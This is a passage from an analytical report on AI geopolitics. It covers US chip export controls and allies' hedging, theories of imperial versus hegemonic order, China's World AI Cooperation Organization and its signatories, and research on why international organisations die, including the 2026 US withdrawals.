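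So far it has partly succeeded. According to tportal, ASML's chief executive said in September 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make 7- and 5-nanometre chips, and perhaps 3-nanometre ones. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and these would go beyond the limits Washington had tried to set. But he expected yields to keep falling until production no longer made economic sense. Huawei's total output of computing power is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. A government may accept such costs if it believes it has no other choice, but an ally that can still buy from Nvidia has little reason to.

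American allies have mostly hedged by building data centres. Canada committed C$2 billion to "sovereign" computing in 2024. Britain promised in 2025 to increase its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and the European Union announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Most of those chips will probably be American designs. The new centres will protect their owners if an American cloud company cuts them off. After an export ban, they would keep running for some years but would eventually need new chips. In the worked example, such centres are a backup that reduces the harm from a cut-off but does little to improve the outside option. They should make allies more comfortable inside an American-led regime, at least until those allies have a good alternative to American chips.

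Developing countries more often hedge by dealing with both powers. Malaysia has said it wants to work with both the United States and China on AI, and Okolo expects others to do the same. India, Kenya, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all stress sovereignty in their AI plans, but she notes that African and Latin American countries are a long way from making their own chips. Zhang likewise thinks most developing economies want affordable tools and the freedom to deal with both sides. Such a government can join an American testing programme while running its public services on a Chinese model, so its membership doesn't prove that it depends on the United States.

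### Has coercion produced compliance or substitution?

US pressure has produced both compliance and substitution, but mostly in different countries. China refused to comply and built substitutes. The Netherlands and Japan complied, at least in part because they shared some of Washington's worries, and they haven't tried to replace American technology throughout the supply chain.

The worked example suggests why compliance now may lead to substitution later. Suppose Washington makes a demand that would cost the member 4 a year, and refusing it carries a 30% chance of a cut-off. The member gets 6 if it obeys, an average of 4 if it refuses, and 3 if it leaves, so it obeys. If a better outside option raised the value of leaving to 8, Washington couldn't demand more than 2 without driving the member out. That option would therefore be worth an extra 2 a year to the member even if it never left.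 Over ten years, ignoring discounting, the member could justify spending up to 20 to develop it.

Compliance also shows up much sooner than alternatives do. The Dutch government could change its licensing rules within a year of the American restrictions, but a serious alternative to American chips or Dutch machines might take a decade or more to develop. A record that begins in the early 2020s will therefore make coercion look more successful than it may turn out to be.

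The allies also have leverage they haven't used. Nvidia's best chips are made in TSMC's factories, which need ASML's machines. If the Netherlands restricted exports of those machines, it could seriously harm the American AI industry, though also ASML. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for military protection, so American control over chip technology can't explain all of its restraint. If it felt it needed that protection less, it might be harder to persuade on chips even if the American lead in AI hadn't shrunk.

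## When do other states reject an institution as imperial?

A government may also turn against a regime because it sees it as a means of domination. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI development shouldn't be a "solo performance" by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If enough governments saw American leadership as domination, a US-led regime could lose members even while it gave them tests, warnings and chips.

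### What makes an arrangement imperial?

Political scientists have given "imperial" a more exact meaning than its common use as a condemnation. In *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (2007), Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright define an empire by the pattern of its relationships. A centre rules several dependent territories through local intermediaries and makes a separate, unequal bargain with each. The dependents have few ties with one another, like a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim. British rule over the princely states of India came close to this pattern. Each prince had his own arrangement with the Crown and kept some control over local affairs in return for obedience.

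Separate bargains make it harder for dependent states to resist together, because a state with good terms has little reason to help one with bad terms. In AI, the United States might offer chips to one country in return for removing Huawei's equipment, to another for investing in American data centres, and to a third for voting with Washington at the United Nations. A single rule about who may buy chips, even a strict one, would be less imperial in this sense, because all the buyers could object to the same thing.

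David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) explains how one state can have authority over others without an empire of this kind. The dominant state provides order, such as protection from attack, and the others accept its right to make some decisions for them. A driver may resent a speeding fine but still accept that the police have the right to impose it, whereas a robbery victim hands over his wallet without accepting that the robber has any right to it. Lake thinks the dominant state has to restrain itself to keep this acceptance. His theory is hard to apply because a government that obeys out of fear behaves much like one that recognises the dominant state's authority.

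In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry describes "liberal hegemony" as an order whose leader is much stronger than its partners but works mainly through rules that also bind it, supplies public goods, and gives its partners ways to influence its decisions. He accepts that the United States behaved more imperially in parts of Latin America and the Middle East than in Western Europe. The same state can therefore run both kinds of order at once, so it makes more sense to judge each arrangement separately than to ask whether America is an empire.

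These accounts suggest four marks of an imperial arrangement.

| Mark | Evidence that it is present | Evidence that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal rules | The leader has rights that it denies to others | The leader obeys the same rules |
| No voice | The leader decides alone | Other members can outvote the leader |
| No exit | The leader punishes a state for leaving | A state that leaves loses only the benefits of membership |
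| Benefits flow to the centre | The leader gains at the other members' expense | All the members gain |

Hungary and France show why the freedom to leave matters. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, Soviet troops overthrew its government. When France left NATO's integrated military command ten years later and told American troops to leave, the United States withdrew them.

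Unequal rules can favour weak states, so they aren't always a sign of empire. Few poor members, for example, would call an institution imperial for charging rich members higher contributions.

### The Baruch Plan

Disputes over nuclear weapons offer two precedents for the charge that an American-backed regime is imperial. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity worldwide, including uranium mining. The authority would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

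The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps and to the loss of its veto. It would have had to open its mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. At the time, most members of the United Nations sided with Washington, so a Soviet government without a veto could expect to lose any important vote.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The United States refused to disarm before there was a way to detect violations. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

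The Baruch Plan's rules would eventually have applied to everyone, but they were unequal during the transition, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States, the stronger side, to complete it. Other states would have a similar objection to a treaty that froze the training of powerful AI models today if it left American laboratories with the best models and promised equality later.

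But the Soviet government had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it might have rejected any plan that stopped the work. The episode shows how a weaker state can object to unequal terms, but it does not show that fairer terms would have persuaded the Soviet government.

### Nuclear apartheid

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made inequality permanent. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate on disarmament. Any of the five can block an amendment.

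India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He objected to permanently dividing the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that couldn't. India also had reasons that had little to do with fairness. It had lost a war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

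Yet almost every country belongs to the treaty. Among UN members, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. If unequal rules were enough to drive states away, we would expect many more to have stayed out or left.

The unequal rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can't explain why Brazil and China stopped rejecting it, because those rules didn't change. Brazil rejected the treaty as discriminatory for about three decades before joining in 1998. By then it had returned to civilian rule and agreed to mutual nuclear inspections with Argentina, its old rival. China, which had also denounced the treaty, joined in 1992 with the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state.

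Members' resentment of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty led 122 states to vote in 2017 for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. Most of them stayed in the older treaty, which still protected them against neighbours acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Joining because exclusion is worse

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains why governments join institutions they dislike. If a few powerful states can go ahead without the others, they can remove the option of keeping things as they were. Gruber applied this to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once Canada had a trade deal with the United States, Mexico had to compare joining with being left out, rather than with the earlier situation in which neither Canada nor Mexico had a deal.

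In an invented example, a country gains 10 a year from selling AI products while no AI regime exists. Several large states then agree to buy only from countries that accept their tests. The country now gains 4 a year if it stays out and 7 if it joins. It joins, although it was better off before the regime existed.

Resentment can be added to the example as a cost, *r*. This might include the votes a government loses at home by accepting foreign rules. The country joins as long as

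7 − *r* > 4, or *r* < 3.

If a rival group then offers a market worth 6.5 a year, the country stays only while its resentment cost, *r*, is below 0.5. A government with an *r* of 1 would have stayed without the offer but would now leave, even though its opinion of the regime hasn't changed.

States that feel dominated are therefore most likely to leave when the alternative is nearly as good as membership. This would explain why so many states put up with the nuclear treaty, since no rival bloc offered them comparable protection on equal terms. As with the risk of a cut-off, better alternatives would make members less willing to tolerate overbearing behavior from Washington.

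### China founds an alternative

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described another response to a disliked institution in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). In competitive regime creation, dissatisfied states set up a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one, and they can do so without leaving the old one. Germany, for example, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency because it thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewables, but it stayed in the older agency too.

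The main example in AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an intergovernmental communications body for former Soviet states. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended both events and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

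Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and deal with AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. The organisation would match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, help train people, coordinate national rules and technical standards, and support open-source development.

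The agreement provides for a Council of all the members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. The Council tries to reach consensus first, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 states that had signed by November became members, attended and voted, 26 of them could pass a decision and 13 could block one, so China couldn't block a decision by itself.

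With fewer members, the thresholds are lower. If only the original 29 joined, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of them could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives the number as 13, but that is only 65% of 20.) The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. With three members, two could hold a meeting and pass decisions together. Magliveras worries that this would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

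Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which puts countries into classes and charges the poorest least. The Council can also take each member's level of development into account. The organisation may earn money from its projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves and the gifts don't distort the organisation's purposes. The agreement leaves the budget's size to be settled later, so it isn't yet clear how much of it would come from China.

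Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval. A member may leave with a year's notice but would still owe any unpaid contributions.

### Who has signed?

The Chinese foreign ministry named only some of the signatories. Supercar Blondie, a website best known for cars, lists all of the first 29 in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

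| Region | First 29 signatories | Signed at the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
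| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Better sources confirm 16 of the 29 names on the first list. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the RCC together name ten, Magliveras adds Brazil, Kenya, Serbia and South Africa, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East adds Cuba and Venezuela. The other 13 names come only from the car website, but its totals of ten African and 12 Asian countries match those in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

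The Chinese foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The table lists 37, and the identity of the other member is unclear. India, Nigeria and Mexico aren't among the 37.

Signing the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization is easier than ratifying it, and it needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the decision printed in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month, bringing the total to two, according to the Russian broadcaster Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Клерк.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives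 the same date for the Russian government's decree. Unless a third state had ratified by then, the date can apply only to the decree.

Kenya is the most interesting WAICO signatory because it also belongs to the AI testing network that the United States founded in 2024. It hasn't had to choose between them, and a government that wants testing methods from one and help with training from the other has good reason to join both. If Kenya ratifies, its WAICO membership will be evidence of hedging rather than exit from US-led governance.

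China isn't in the G7, the OECD or the testing network, and few of WAICO's other signatories had ever belonged to an American-led AI body that they could leave. WAICO is therefore weak evidence that perceived domination makes members leave. It is better evidence that countries outside such bodies will join an alternative when they can.

### How different is WAICO?

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI governance instruments and institutions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they had to judge WAICO by China's statements about it.

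They coded each case from a public document. They recorded how it admits members, how broad its membership is on a scale from 0 to 1, and how strongly it emphasises development on a scale from 0 to 2. They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, which makes a formalization score out of five. Finally, they scored how much each document emphasises certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into an index of orientation:

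orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
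| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| AI testing network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The table shows nine of the 15 cases. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine membership open to every state with a strong orientation towards sovereignty and development, and the initiative is a declaration rather than an organisation. Guey and colleagues also found that none of the eight Western or like-minded cases put development at the centre, and six scored zero on it.

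The orientation index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's score of +1.0 may therefore reflect balance. This doesn't remove the gap between WAICO and the Western bodies, but it makes zero a poor dividing line.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They didn't test whether different coders would reach the same scores, they chose the two main dimensions themselves, and their 15 cases were drawn from more than 100 bodies. They also compared a founding statement with finished legal texts, even though promises tend to be broader than laws. The researchers' location is a reason to check the scores rather than dismiss them, and they have published their data so that others can.

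WAICO's score of one out of five for formalization is already out of date. With the signed agreement, it now has a charter, voting rules, a list of signatories and plans for a secretariat. By the same method it would probably score at least four on paper, level with the OECD principles, but that score wouldn't show whether it can do any work. In November, 第一财经 reported that the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about preparations to set it up.

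Guey and colleagues also made three predictions about WAICO, and evidence from its first months mostly supports them. They expected most members to be developing countries, and most are. They expected no political test for entry, and Magliveras found none in the agreement, although the Council could still reject an applicant. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group that joined forces with the OECD in 2024. Of the 37 identified signatories, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had belonged to the partnership.

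The researchers think WAICO looks less like a rival rulebook than "a caucus with an address", where developing countries could agree on a position before taking it to the United Nations. If so, it would threaten American influence over global rules more than it would threaten the testing network, whose work doesn't depend on how developing countries vote.

### What do developing countries want?

Developing countries mostly ask for a say in the rules and for help in using AI. The African Union complains mainly about lacking a say. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how it demanded in 2022 that Africans set out their own ethics and policies for AI, and called in 2024 for global arrangements to reflect the views of the Global South. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, avoids depending on any one great power by dealing with several at once. It works on compatible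 standards with Washington, takes part in discussions of China's AI initiative, and develops infrastructure and skills with India.

Turbov and his colleagues also analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies and found more agreement than they had expected. Even NATO and the African Union share many goals, such as AI decisions that people can examine and challenge. The bodies differ over methods, with ASEAN wanting citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them and the African Union wanting explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that this kind of agreement is more durable than a negotiated deal, because each body reached it by facing similar problems and nobody can dismiss it as a Western imposition.

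That is plausible for broad goals, but broad goals are easy to share. Two governments can both want accountable AI and still disagree about whether American inspectors may examine a laboratory. The finding suggests that developing countries object less to what Western governments want from AI than to who decides.

Decisions at the United Nations point the same way. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one in March on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one in July on helping countries develop AI skills. Each government supported the other's text. In February 2026, by contrast, the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI despite strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Most governments evidently wanted a body in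 which they had a say and were willing to outvote Washington to get it. But they sacrificed little by doing so, because the vote didn't require anyone to give up American chips or models.

Opinion surveys suggest that people who distrust the United States don't necessarily trust China. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most of these countries are rich, so the results are weak evidence about opinion in Laos or Zambia. The survey also measured the views of citizens, but governments decide which institutions to join.

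Gruber's argument implies that states can stay in an institution despite low trust in it, so these votes and surveys are better evidence of how many governments would like an alternative than of how many would leave if they had none.

### Applying the marks to Washington and Beijing

The four marks give different results for different arrangements, even when the same government leads them.

| Arrangement | Unequal rules? | Voice for others? | Free to leave? | Who benefits? |
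|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls | Yes, Washington sets terms for each country | Only through lobbying | Yes, but other suppliers are weaker | The United States gains leverage, and favoured buyers get chips |
| AI testing network | No binding rules, but unequal access to models | Yes | Yes | Members share methods |
| Chinese rare-earth controls | Yes, Beijing decides who gets a licence | Only through lobbying | Yes, but other suppliers are scarce | China gains leverage, and licensed buyers get materials |
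| WAICO | No, on paper | Yes, on paper | Yes, with a year's notice | Too early to know |

The charge of empire fits American chip controls best, especially when Washington bargains with buyers one at a time. The Biden administration's three tiers were openly unequal, but each country could at least see how it ranked. Separate deals may treat some buyers more gently and still come closer to Nexon and Wright's image of empire as a wheel without a rim, in which states are tied to the center but not to each other. Even close allies object to having no say, as the European ministers did over the proposed limits on ASML. Pax Silica is less imperial on paper because its signatories keep their own rules.

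China's rare-earth controls have the same features, and the countries whose goods the October 2025 rule would have covered had no say in it. A government that leaves an American-led regime because it resents such treatment can't assume that China will treat it better.

WAICO does much better by its written rules, because its members could outvote China and leave without punishment, but it could be more unequal in practice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Xi has promised Chinese funding for 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes and cooperation centres for developing countries. If the Council chose the projects by agreed criteria, the members would share control of the benefits. If Beijing instead negotiated them country by country and expected each recipient to use Chinese models or support Chinese positions, the relationships would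 be hub and spoke despite the voting rules.

The same test applies to American help, such as a package of chips and models that Washington negotiates with each buyer. For both powers, the best evidence against the charge of imperialism would be a decision that the leading state opposed, failed to block and then obeyed. WAICO is too new to have produced one. American-led AI arrangements are slightly older, but most of them don't hold binding votes that the United States could lose.

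## How often do international organisations die, and what predicts it?

The AI arrangements that Washington and Beijing lead are too young to show whether they will last, but governments have been founding international organisations for two centuries. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, although many political scientists had assumed that such organisations almost never die.

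### What counts as a death?

The 39% depends on a broad definition. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead if its members dissolve it, its treaty expires, it does nothing for more than ten years, it merges into another body, or a substantially different successor takes over its work. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations and another 40 merged or were absorbed, so some of their cooperation may have continued. If only dissolution, expiry and inactivity count, 110 organisations died, or about 20%.

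Even when major international organisations end, parts of them often survive. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal features or assets of 21 continued in other institutions.

Hollow institutions, or zombies, are common too. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52% were alive and functioning, 38% were zombies, and 10% were essentially dead. Counting every organisation that still existed would give a survival rate of 90%, but about 42% of those survivors were zombies.

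Some hollow institutions recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012, so it would have counted as dead in the meantime under a ten-year inactivity rule. Gray has since proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which helps distinguish a temporary lull from a lasting decline.

Two other studies defined death more strictly than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did and examined what predicts it. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) looked at how organisations are designed, and *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) at what happens when members leave.

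| Study | Sample | Period | What counts as death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 formal organisations | 1815–2015 | Dissolution, expiry, ten years' inactivity, merger or succession | 39% dead |
| Gray | Economic organisations | From 1950 | Exit or abandonment, with zombies counted separately | 10% dead, 38% zombies |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 formal organisations | 1815–2014 | Fewer than three members, no secretariat, or no full meeting for ten years, and no successor | 24% dead, 17% replaced or absorbed |
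| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 formal organisations | 1909–2014 | As in the row above | 26% dead |

### When do organisations die?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average. That average leaves out organisations that still exist, so it understates how long a new one can be expected to last. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. Debre and Dijkstra, accounting for survivors, estimated a median lifespan of about 65 years. Both studies found that organisations are most likely to die in their first few decades.

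Deaths also cluster in periods of political upheaval. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calculated the share of existing organisations that died in each decade.

| Decade | Share that died | Decade | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 4% | 1960s | 16% |
| 1910s | 19% | 1970s | 12% |
| 1920s | 18% | 1980s | 5% |
| 1930s | 25% | 1990s | 18% |
| 1940s | 29% | 2000s | 8% |
| 1950s | 18% | | |

The death rate of international organisations fell in the 1970s and 1980s, when scholars were most worried about American decline. It rose again in the 1990s, when American power was at a peak but the Soviet Union had just collapsed. This suggests that organisations survive a gradual shift in power better than a world war or the sudden end of a great power. This is only rough evidence, because American power declined less in the 1970s and 1980s than people thought, and many of the organisations had little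 to do with the United States.

### What do the survivors have in common?

The First World War shows how unevenly a shock can affect organisations. Of the 47 international organisations that existed when it began, 16 had died by 1929. Only two of the 19 technical organisations died, compared with six of the ten economic ones and both of the security ones. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, twice as many as those that died.

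The pattern is similar over the whole period. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used survival analysis, a method that estimates how likely an organisation is to die at a given time if it has lasted until then. Her figures imply that technical and scientific organisations had about a 40% lower risk of death than economic ones. Technical bodies that ended were more likely than other kinds to merge or have a successor. She suggests technical work lasts because it is useful and governments rarely quarrel over it.

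Organisations with more members also lasted longer, although this may be because successful organisations attract more members. Of those with worldwide membership, 28% had died, compared with 41% of regional ones. She estimates that European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, but this figure is hard to interpret. In the same calculation, organisations that restrict their membership have a much lower risk. Nearly all regional organisations do this, so the two effects partly cancel out.

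Debre and Dijkstra found that secretariat size was the best predictor of survival. Since 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff have had a nearly 90% lower risk of death than smaller ones, after allowing for other differences. Only four large organisations in their sample died. Three, including the League of Nations, ended after enormous political shocks. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked in the rapidly changing field of computing and faced competition from UNESCO. A later article, *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022), identified 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and confirmed that they die at a much lower rate than minor ones.

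A large staff could help an organisation survive by finding compromises between governments, looking for new donors, or taking on new tasks when the old ones are finished. But Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that major powers may give large staffs to the organisations they already want to keep.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose governments value 50 organisations and neglect another 50, and over some period 10% of the valued ones and 50% of the neglected ones die, regardless of staff size. If 40 valued and ten neglected organisations have large staffs, nine of those 50 will die, or 18%. Of the 50 with small staffs, 21 will die, or 42%. Large staffs would seem to cut the risk of death by more than half, even though they had no effect.

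There is also a problem with the staff data. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the rest had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation without exact numbers as small if they found no sign in other sources of a sizeable staff. Some large but little-known organisations that died may therefore have been counted as small, which would exaggerate the benefit of size.

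The same study found no significant link between an organisation's death and the distribution of power among its members. This is weak evidence against the idea that organisations generally need a hegemon. The sample included only 36 deaths, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured who had power in a given year, rather than what happened when a leader that had paid for an organisation began to weaken.

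### Do organisations die when members leave?

Governments announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that most of the organisations survived. The organisation later died after about 13% of withdrawals, sometimes many years later. Only 7% of the organisations that died had earlier had a member withdraw. After 40% of withdrawals, the state that left eventually rejoined.

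They conclude that an average withdrawal doesn't make an organisation more likely to die. Their best estimate is that a withdrawal raises the risk of death in the following year by more than half, but the true effect could be anything from a 60% reduction to a sixfold increase. Withdrawals and deaths are both rare, and they seldom occur close together.

The departure of a founding member is more worrying, as it was associated with about five times the usual risk of death, although the plausible range runs from 1.4 to nearly 20 times. Founders may take legitimacy and leadership with them. They may also leave because the organisation is already failing, as several members of the Warsaw Pact did at the end of the Cold War.

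Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that organisations survive longer after economically powerful members leave, but the evidence is weak and offers little reassurance about bodies that depend on the United States. Their model puts the risk of death in the year after such an exit at practically zero, probably because none of the organisations happened to die in that year rather than because losing a rich member protected them.

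Of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived and five died. But a member counts as powerful if its economy is among the three largest or the top 20% in the organisation, so the exits include South Africa's departure from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Few of these states supplied as much of what their organisation needed as the United States supplies to some AI arrangements.

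The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, none of them died and the United States rejoined six. But they also list its 1982 exit from the International Tin Council, which died in 1990. They may have left this case out of the count because the United States let its membership lapse by not signing a new treaty.

Organisations whose members came back had a lower risk of death, but this comparison also has a selection problem, because a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists. The link therefore doesn't show that the prospect of return keeps organisations alive.

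When one state leaves an organisation, others sometimes follow. In earlier work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that contagion was one of the main causes of withdrawal. Yet no organisation in their 2024 data had more than five members announce their departure in a single year. A painful exit can also discourage other members from leaving. Support for European integration rose in other member states after Britain voted to leave the European Union.

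It is also unclear how much an organisation's risk of dying rises when several members leave. An earlier draft of the published study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found a significant increase, but the published version did not. Because the result changed between versions, neither finding should be given much weight.

### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the bodies no longer served American interests. The order followed a review he had begun in February 2025.

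The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers treaty organisations such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, informal groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition, and parts of the UN such as its Department of Economic and Social Affairs. A state can't formally resign from a UN department, so for UN bodies the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

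The United States stayed in the main technical bodies. CSIS's *Opting Out* lists the International Telecommunication Union and the agencies for atomic energy, shipping and civil aviation among them. This fits the finding that technical organisations are relatively safe, though it reflects one administration's choices.

The US exits involve little money. IDDRI, a French policy institute, estimates that those announced between January 2025 and January 2026 account for only 4% of US contributions to international organisations in 2023. But total US contributions have fallen sharply since then, and IDDRI thinks that in 2026 they could be a quarter of their 2024 level. Most of the money at risk is therefore for organisations that the United States hasn't left. A list of exits is a poor measure of leader withdrawal, because a state can stop supporting an organisation while remaining a member.

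The United States has long paid about 22% of the UN's core budget, according to DevelopmentAid's *U.S. walks away. Trump’s 66-body exit shakes world system, rewrites global power*. If it paid nothing, the other members would have to contribute 28% more to make up the difference. But the United States may not stop paying entirely. Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* notes that the State Department was promising $2 billion for UN humanitarian work in 2026 and that Congress supported a bill to keep funding the UN's administration and peacekeeping.

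There is less evidence about staff. DevelopmentAid reports that earlier funding freezes led to layoffs and clinic closures at health organisations. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, reporting on cuts in Geneva, repeats a 2025 Swiss forecast that the UN's AIDS programme would shrink from 127 staff to 19. That figure is a projection, not a measured effect of the January order.

IDDRI found that no other state had yet followed the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) argues that exits can leave the remaining members more united and that states that leave often return. Both claims are consistent with the earlier research, but the university is one of the 66 bodies and has reason to hope they are true.

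These exits will take years to appear in statistics on organisational death. Under the ten-year rule, an organisation that stopped all activity in January 2026 wouldn't count as dead until 2036. Cuts to its budget, staff and meetings would be visible much sooner.

### What can this say about AI bodies?

Studies of how often international organisations die cover those with at least three member states, regular meetings and a permanent secretariat or headquarters. Many AI arrangements don't fit this description. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, so its Hiroshima Process wouldn't be in the data. Pax Silica and the AI testing network have no founding treaty. WAICO would qualify once it was operating. The OECD already qualifies, but it could survive for decades after ending its work on AI.

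Informal bodies are hard to study because their members can neglect them without dissolving them, so there may be no date on which they died. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that, according to the main theories of institutions, informal bodies should be less robust than formal organisations. The nearest evidence she cites is that, between 1981 and 1992, bodies created by existing organisations died at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states, though the former weren't necessarily informal.

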